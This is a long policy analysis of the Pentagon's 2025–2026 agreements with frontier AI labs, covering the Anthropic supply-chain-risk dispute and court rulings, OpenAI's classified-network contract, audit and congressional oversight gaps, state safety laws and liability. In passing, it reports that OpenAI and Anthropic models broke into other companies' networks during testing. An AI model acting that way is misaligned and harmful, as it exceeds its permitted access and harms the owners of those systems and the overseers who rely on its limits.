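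An AI vendor can also keep control of its product after the sale, unlike a company that sells the Army a truck. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety software that runs alongside its models on the Pentagon's classified network, including the power to update it. If that software blocks a lawful request, the published parts of the contract do not specify whether OpenAI or the Pentagon has the final say.

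The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI labs most resemble the commercial supplier model. The labs had paid for their main products themselves, kept ownership of them, and earned most of their money from other customers. The agreements added a limited amount of custom military work, which resembled the early stages of a weapons program.

### Four objections to the comparison

The first objection is that private investors are paying for frontier AI. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each used about 0.4% of US annual output, which it equates to $100 billion a year today. Anthropic alone has therefore raised more than a year's spending on either program, adjusted for the size of the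 economy.

This weakens the comparison with Hanford and the primes, where much of the government's control came from its funding. It weakens the comparison with Bell Labs less, because the government did not pay for most of AT&T's research either, but could still force the company to license its patents and eventually break it up.

Another difference is that a lab's dealings with the military can affect its civilian sales. After OpenAI announced its deal for the classified network in February 2026, ChatGPT uninstalls jumped 295% in a day and Claude downloads rose 51% over the weekend, according to Quartz. The number of businesses spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic also more than doubled in the months after its dispute with the Pentagon.

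The older contractors also had civilian customers, but the labs sell versions of the same product to both soldiers and civilians, so a change made for one group may affect the other.

The third objection is that the labs have rivals. The Army would have had great difficulty replacing DuPont in 1943, but in 2025 the Pentagon signed similar agreements with four labs. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but said its lead might be temporary. Competition gives the Pentagon a bargaining advantage that it lacks with the F-35. It also means that controlling one lab would not give the government control of the technology. The mergers among the prime defense contractors suggest that such competition may not last.

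Finally, someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like, whereas anyone who wanted Hanford's plutonium had to steal the metal or build a plant to make more. Controlling the place that made a model therefore gives much less control over where the model ends up. This is a serious problem for any plan based on Hanford, though running a large model still takes chips and electricity, which governments can control more easily.

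Bell Labs is again the better comparison, because its most valuable products were also ideas that others could use. The government wanted those ideas to spread, but it wants some uses of AI to spread and others not to. The older contractor models offer little help in separating the two.

### Critics of the Manhattan Project analogy

Nuclear comparisons have become common in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2."

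In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy and that analysts have neglected three parts of the analogy: who commands the technology, how safety works and what it means to call AI a Manhattan Project. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the heads of frontier labs also make enormously important decisions as individuals when they release models. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while harm from a model may come later, when some of its many users misuse it.

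Gibbons thinks the analogy is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. That is fair, though a chief executive has less complete power over a model than a president has over a launch, because directors and the government can intervene. The two kinds of power also differ in the harm they can do and in accountability, since a president holds public office and must answer to voters.

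Gibbons's criticism applies less to the comparison of contracts. Private insurance might not cover the worst AI accidents, so DuPont's indemnity would be relevant even if AI had nothing else in common with a bomb.

Chessen and Martell object to using the Manhattan Project as a model for building AGI. Martell was the first head of the Pentagon office that later signed the 2025 agreements, and Chessen works at RAND. They argue that a secret military program would concentrate power and make the public suspicious. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust partly because people associated it with weapons.

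Chessen and Martell also think a Manhattan Project for AGI would have the wrong goal. The original project was meant to produce one weapon, but AGI would be a general-purpose technology, and a country would benefit most by using it throughout its economy. Trying to keep the knowledge secret would probably fail and would slow Americans down. A race to build power stations and data centers could also favor China, which excels at large construction projects. They prefer the Apollo program, which was public and under civilian leadership, and would add money for safety research, education and neglected technical approaches.

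Under Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project, however, the economic benefits of a system that could decide a war would not justify leaving it where a rival could steal it. Both arguments could be right about different systems. A government might guard a few dangerous models and encourage people to use the rest, but someone would have to decide which models belonged in each group.

Using Apollo as the model would not settle the questions about contractors either. NASA led the program, but companies such as North American Aviation and Grumman built the spacecraft, largely under contracts that reimbursed their costs. On the five points of comparison, Apollo was closer to a weapons program than its peaceful purpose suggests. It was open because of how NASA ran it and because Congress scrutinized it.

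The 2025 agreements did not resemble the Manhattan Project. The government did not take over the labs or pay for their main research, and the companies kept selling their models to the public. Chessen and Martell's objections are stronger against proposals for a future AGI project than against these agreements.

### Did 2026 bring the labs closer to the primes?

Dubach expects AI labs to become defense contractors much faster than Lockheed, which took about 50 years. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026, up from an AI budget of $1.8 billion the year before. Dubach argues that long contracts and the high cost of switching suppliers will gradually turn the labs into defense contractors, but is more confident about the direction of this change than its timing.

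In 2026, OpenAI and Google extended their work to classified networks, where Anthropic says it has had models since June 2024. xAI's new owner, SpaceX, was already launching military satellites, so one of the four labs now belongs to an established defense contractor.

But the labs' other business grew quickly too. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times its level a year earlier, so its government sales would have had to grow just as fast to keep the same share of revenue. At its third-quarter pace, the company would need about $24 billion a year from the government to reach Boeing's 35.8% share. That is well above the Pentagon's entire $13.4 billion request for AI and autonomous systems.

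The government gained more control over Anthropic by issuing orders than by buying its products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched them off for all customers to make sure it complied. The restrictions later ended and the models returned. Fortune (2026) reported a warning that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order.

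The labs' military work moved closer to that of the prime contractors in 2026, but the companies did not become dependent on the Pentagon. The export restrictions were more like the government's treatment of AT&T, since they affected a company's civilian business whether or not it sold anything to the state. But AT&T dealt with permanent commissions that mainly set prices under established rules, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw two products from all its customers because of a temporary restriction.

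## Can a contractor refuse the government's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. It kept its limits, but within a week the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and designated it a supply chain risk. By autumn two federal courts had disagreed about whether the government could do this.

### From the memo to the deadline

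Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. The policy was otherwise permissive. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both limits were in force.

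In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this request general policy. His AI strategy memo gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the memo also directed officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." That wording could cover refusals built into a model as well as limits written into a contract.

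Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. A supplier is well placed to judge how reliable its product is, but it has less claim to decide whether surveillance law is adequate, which is normally a question for Congress.

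Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

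The two threats are hard to justify together, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without. The Defense Production Act was also poorly suited to the dispute. The government usually uses it to have its orders filled first, but Anthropic was already willing to supply Claude and disagreed only over the terms. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act have generally let a company reject a priority order from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Act, so no court has ruled on the question.

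On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### Announced in February, signed in March

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

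Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. Some accounts date the designation to February because it was announced then.

The letter was much narrower than the post. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. But other agencies had already begun to follow the President's order. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Anthropic's products, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used them.

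The two sides were still negotiating. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defense. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

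### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the designation** | Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
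| **First ruling** | March 26: blocked the government's actions for the time being | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
| **Main ruling** | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| **Latest known position** | Government's appeal of the March ruling still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing still open on November 20 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether Anthropic met Congress's 2010 definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned, in a four-page memo justifying the designation, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

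The evidence did not support this. Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has it. It also cannot update one remotely, because each new version is a complete replacement that the Pentagon tests before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the government also feared undisclosed guardrails inside the models.

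The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Judge Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she canceled the designation made under the 2010 law, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out the President's order.

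Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. It also left the other designation in place, as *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

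The appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the majority's view that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

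The judges' questions in May suggest that concern about the model's unpredictability persuaded the majority. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas raised this concern, and Rao called the model "a fundamental black box." But the same could be said of the models that the Pentagon bought from Anthropic's rivals. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Secretary can choose which lab to exclude, and arguing about terms makes a lab easier to distrust.

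Anthropic made a similar point on October 13, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority used a dictionary to define key terms, even though Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind.

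The judges did have a reason for caution, because the United States was at war with Iran when the same panel refused to pause the designation in April. The panel weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained vital technology during a conflict. Courts usually defer to the executive in such cases, though the full D.C. Circuit has not always done so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive, and expects it to rehear this one.

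The two rulings contradict each other on the Constitution, because the appeals court found no violation of Anthropic's rights. They are easier to reconcile on the government's powers, because a court could let the Pentagon keep Claude out of military systems and still forbid the Pentagon from cutting off a company's civilian customers.

Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing Claude, and had finished about two-thirds of the work by June, according to MeriTalk. It planned to finish by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The designation may also reach further in practice than in law. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious company may find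 that simpler than proving that it never uses Claude in its military work.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for the classified network hours after Hegseth's post. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

OpenAI's stated limits resemble Anthropic's. A company spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The two companies' limits differ mainly in who interprets them. Anthropic wanted flat prohibitions, while OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies, so the Pentagon initially decides what they mean. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, but outsiders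 cannot check how this works without the full text.

Many users and employees objected, and on March 2 Altman published amendments. One prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services.

Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could allow a lot. For example, an analyst might ask for a summary of a foreign group's messages, and the model might also profile the Americans who wrote to the group. The Pentagon could reply that it was only looking for foreigners.

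OpenAI could do little about this through the contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later. Under an other transaction agreement, the company has that procedure only if the two sides included one in the agreement. It may have the right to end the agreement, but the use it objected to will already have happened.

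OpenAI is in a stronger technical position than Anthropic was, because it keeps security-cleared staff involved and runs its own safety software, including classifiers that detect or block certain requests. Anthropic had firmer contract wording but could not see what the military asked Claude to do. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. OpenAI would have a better chance of finding out whether its own models had been used in such a strike.

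The engineers whom OpenAI agreed to place with the military may also notice misuse that nobody at headquarters would see. But their job is to make the system work, and none of the published text gives them the power to stop anything. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

The Pentagon may not tolerate OpenAI's safety software forever. Altman hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

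The disputed text about "minimal refusal rates" fits this concern, because Hegseth asked in his January memo for a model that seldom refuses. If the text appeared only in drafts, as OpenAI and the Pentagon say, it was a request that OpenAI ultimately did not accept.

### Who should set the limits?

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin described the Pentagon's position that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI lab. If several suppliers each set their own rules, commanders would have to remember which model allows what, and a company could add new rules after the military had come to depend on its model. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute,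 a research group aligned with President Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such rules create.

One episode supports this worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a general would not want to depend on a phone call to a supplier during an attack.

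Anthropic's principle is that a company can decide what it sells, but it did not claim a right to direct the military. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The law does not generally require a company to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and a supplier that knows how its product fails should be free to say so.

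These principles are compatible as long as each side can walk away. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and even Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic cheaply, since it had committed only about $2 million at signing. According to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, the department used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

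The Pentagon's better argument is that Claude was built into other companies' systems, where replacing it took months. The Pentagon could reasonably want contractors to stop building new military products on a model it planned to remove. That could justify a narrow exclusion, but not a ban on contractors using Claude to write their marketing copy.

### What refusal would have meant for the older contractors

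DuPont tried to refuse the Hanford project but gave in when Groves told the company how much the President wanted it. The government could have gone further, since the 1940 draft law let the President place compulsory orders with manufacturers and take over the plants of those that refused. But seizing a DuPont factory might not have produced a reactor, because the Army needed the willing cooperation of the company's engineers. An order to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act might have run into the same problem if it had required the company to train a new model.

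DuPont could not block a particular use of the plutonium, which belonged to the government. It could only leave, and the plant kept running after it did.

A federally funded research center can turn down its sponsor, but the center may not survive. After the Army quarreled with Johns Hopkins University in 1961, it moved the research staff to a new center. The Pentagon could not do this with Anthropic, because the company employs the staff and owns the model, so it had to turn to rival labs.

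AT&T could refuse some government requests but not others. It could legally have declined to run the Sandia weapons laboratory in 1949, though refusing would have been risky four months after the Justice Department sued to break it up. It gave up the job in 1993 without being punished. As operator of the Bell telephone system, however, it had a duty to serve everyone in its territory, so it could not have cut off the Pentagon over what officers discussed on the line. If lawmakers regulated AI labs like utilities and made them serve all customers on equal terms, a lab would find it much harder to refuse the military.

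Weapons companies can decline to bid, and they often bargain hard over price and technical data, but they do not try to choose the missions of aircraft they have delivered. A company like Lockheed Martin could hardly risk such a dispute, because it gets more than nine-tenths of its revenue from government and defense work. The Pentagon accounted for so little of Anthropic's income that Anthropic could risk one, and the threat to its other customers was therefore much more serious than losing the contract.

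### Google and Project Maven

Google had already shown that a technology company could leave a military AI project. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used Google's software to help analyze drone footage. In June Google told them it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The Pentagon did not designate Google a supply chain risk, and in 2022 Google won a share of the department's main cloud computing contract. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on weapons work and signed its prototype agreement with the Pentagon.

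The government could let Google go more easily than Anthropic. Google left Maven when its contract ended and did not ask to stay on its own conditions. Anthropic's model was already part of military operations, and the company wanted to keep supplying it with two uses excluded. The politics had also changed. Google's employees had forced their company out of Maven, while the hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff who signed a letter supporting Anthropic in 2026 won, at most, some amendments to OpenAI's contract.

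Maven continued under Palantir after Google left, and Anthropic's model Claude later became part of Maven Smart System. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was proposing targets in Iran in early 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms.

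## Who can inspect the labs and make them answer for harm?

Auditors, Congress, the courts and the public mostly depend on what the Pentagon and the labs disclose. The Pentagon knows more than any outsider about how the military uses AI models, but the labs know more than it does about how the models work. No public document shows who would pay if a military AI model hurt somebody.

### What the agreements leave out

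A standard federal contract includes many protections for the government by default, but an other transaction agreement, the kind the four labs signed in 2025, contains only the terms the two sides write into it.

Officials told GAO that generally only the government can withdraw from a standard contract, but that either side can withdraw from some "other transaction" agreements. Tillipman points out that the Contract Disputes Act, which ordinarily governs claims against the government under its contracts, does not cover "other transaction" agreements.

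Officials also see less of a company's costs, because the cost accounting standards do not apply automatically and the Pentagon's auditors are harder to bring in. One official who had run a production agreement of this kind told GAO that a standard contract would have got the government a better deal. The loss of cost information matters less for AI models than for missiles, because a standard contract for a commercial product does not require certified cost data either.

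The flexible agreements have advantages. One official told GAO that proposals for a standard contract take three to six months to arrive, compared with one to two months for an other transaction agreement. The two sides can draft the description of the work together, and officials can change it more easily as the technology develops. But the Pentagon warns in its guide that these agreements are not always faster, since every term is open to negotiation.

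This freedom could even produce stronger oversight than a standard contract. Officials could ask for usage records, outside testing or early warning of a new model's dangers, which a contract for office software would not normally include. But they have to know what to ask for, and one part of the Defense Department has turned down requests for production agreements because it had too few experienced people to write them.

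*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI memo, argues that the department is losing expertise just as it needs more. The memo treats testing, security approvals and contracting procedures as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the staff who would have to judge which safeguards the department can do without.

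### Can the Pentagon check what it buys?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases by the Pentagon, GSA, and the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. Officials at those agencies and the Commerce Department described the same six problems: too few technical experts, unclear rights to data, slow contracting, vague requirements, difficulty testing the products, and unpredictable costs.

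The Pentagon first paid for Maven without clear written requirements because it wanted the system quickly. Officials then found they could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliveries, and they are now writing performance measures into later contracts.

Sometimes an agency has no contract terms on AI to enforce. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added an unrequested chatbot. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get an AI planning tool in time for a deadline, but could not require the vendor to test it after the award.

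In one case, officials rejected a company's proposal to license AI for a new Army combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. Veterans Affairs dropped a system for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in survey responses because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. Officials wrote down no lessons from it, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons.

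GAO did not choose the 13 purchases as a representative sample, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. It looked at the labs' $200 million agreements only briefly. Still, the shortage of experts is a bad sign for those agreements, because frontier models are harder to test than a maintenance chatbot. Officials at the government's standards agency told GAO that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist yet.

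The Pentagon's independent weapons testers are also under strain. In June, GAO warned that the push to field weapons faster could outpace the testing office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The year before, Hegseth had ordered the office's staff cut by about half.

### What auditors and Congress can demand

GAO has a right to examine company records under some prototype agreements. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, as amended in December 2024, requires a clause granting this right when an agreement provides for payments of more than $5 million. The labs' agreements exceed that threshold if the $200 million ceiling counts, but perhaps not if only the $2 million committed at signing counts.

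The law exempts a company that had no other agreement allowing government audits in the previous year, so a newcomer to federal work can avoid the clause. The head of the contracting office can also waive it in the public interest after notifying Congress. GAO's right ends three years after the final payment.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate the AI agreements too, but can only recommend changes.

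Congress gets little advance notice. The Pentagon must give the defense committees 30 days' notice before signing a prototype agreement only when it expects to spend more than $500 million, and the ceiling on each lab's agreement was well below that. For follow-on production, the threshold is $100 million, but officials can wait until the award to notify the committees.

Congress also receives a yearly report on these agreements, but the report has been unreliable. The report for fiscal year 2023 listed 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototypes. GAO found that only seven were. Most of the rest were other transaction agreements. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of their data request.

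Congress can subpoena witnesses, withhold funding or change the law. But when AI executives met President Trump at the White House in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The White House's November limits on what contractors may tell Congress make it harder for members to investigate on their own.

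### Courts, the press and the public

Courts can compel the government and a lab to produce evidence, but only after somebody sues. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed the Pentagon's reasons for excluding the company and established that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. If a model analyzed someone's messages for an intelligence agency, that person would probably never find out, and so could not sue.

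The Intercept had to sue to see even redacted versions of the labs' agreements. Most federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses, but the Defense Department does not have to. GAO's auditors chose their Pentagon cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

Public pressure can still change a contract. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's March amendments to a backlash from users and employees, not to any formal legal review. But customers cannot check whether the Pentagon follows the new wording.

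### Tillipman's case against "regulation by contract"

The government and individual companies now set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by agreement, a system Tillipman calls "regulation by contract." Public law would normally set these limits.

A contract binds only the parties who signed it. If OpenAI's agreement forbids a kind of surveillance, the military may be able to use another company's model for it. The parties can also rewrite a contract in private, without the public process Congress must follow to change a law.

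Enforcement is weaker still when a model reaches the military inside another company's product. The lab may have a contract only with that company, which has its own contract with the government, and the two contracts may set different limits.

A lab's last resort is to withdraw its model, but even that may be impossible in wartime. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

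Tillipman also sees a contradiction in the government's policy. The government is removing standard procurement rules, so more depends on each negotiation, but its insistence on "any lawful use" limits what can be negotiated. GSA has proposed a similar requirement for civilian agencies.

The best defense of these contracts is that Congress has not written detailed rules for military AI, and negotiated limits are better than none. The Constitution and the surveillance laws also bind the government regardless of a contract's terms, as Tillipman accepts. But those laws leave many questions about AI open, and the Pentagon is the first to answer them.

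The President can set rules for every supplier at once. A June 2026 memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban covers every company's models, but it mostly forbids what was already illegal, and a president can withdraw it. The memorandum also gives the government more power over a lab that objects, because it lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy.

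### Should labs forecast their own risks?

The 2025 agreements require each lab to forecast risks for the Pentagon, including those of its own future models. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, has called this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that it was also a "subversion of democratic processes," because companies would decide which life-or-death risks count. She wants independent assessments instead.

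Khlaaf thinks the labs overplay some risks, including an AI arms race and human extinction. Such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. A lab has much less to gain by telling a customer that its current model misreads satellite images.

Khlaaf argues that the labs are unfit to design safeguards, citing the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other companies' networks during testing. But the labs disclosed those incidents themselves, and outsiders might not have found them for a long time. Another reply is that only the lab has seen its unreleased models, so the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask about them.

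Both arguments support giving the government the ability to evaluate the models itself. Horowitz, whom Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes on the administration's AI policy, reaches this conclusion because he thinks the labs are raising alarms for good reasons but also have "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities." With that ability, the government could treat a lab's forecast as a lead to investigate. Officials could also compare old forecasts with what the models did, to see whose warnings deserved attention.

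### The White House's unpublished framework

In 2026 the government began to arrange its own tests. By May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On June 2, President Trump signed an order that asked companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. The order has the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to qualify, and Axios reported that it gave CAISI no role.

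The White House worked out the details later, mostly in private. In early August it invited AI companies to review its draft framework, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the strategy as "ad-hoc" while technology companies suggested ways to keep federal contracts going. Many details of the process remained confidential, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized the framework that month but had not published it as of September 10.

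The companies helped review rules that would apply to them, but the public could not read those rules. There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since publishing test questions would help companies train their models to pass, and publishing details of a weakness would help attackers. Those reasons do not apply to basic facts such as which models the framework covers and what happens when one fails.

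A later agreement was more open. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. It is only "morally binding," according to the headline of Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

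| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

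The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but public rules govern those audits.

The White House task force that negotiated the deadlines also has a conflict of interest. Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, is one of its vice chairs, so he is helping to oversee the safety of a company that his department is fighting in court.

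CAISI could be a more independent judge, but it is weak. The center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A White House office had also begun receiving informal reports from the center's staff, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). These reports may help the President's advisers, but they make the center's findings less independent of the officials who are promoting and buying AI.

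### What the states require

Three states impose duties on large AI developers whether or not they have a federal contract. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident.

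Unlike the audits promised to the White House, those in Illinois will be compulsory. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum is $3 million, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a critical history of these laws. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than half an hour. The article also criticizes lawmakers in California and New York for dropping mandatory safety duties and keeping only transparency requirements.

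In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. State officials are also unlikely to learn much about what a model does on a classified military network.

### Who pays if a model causes harm?

If a model wrongly identifies a house as a military target, an officer approves the strike, and a family dies, the family's relatives would probably get nothing from an American court. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' carelessness, but it excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. It also excludes many policy decisions, such as the decision to use AI for targeting.

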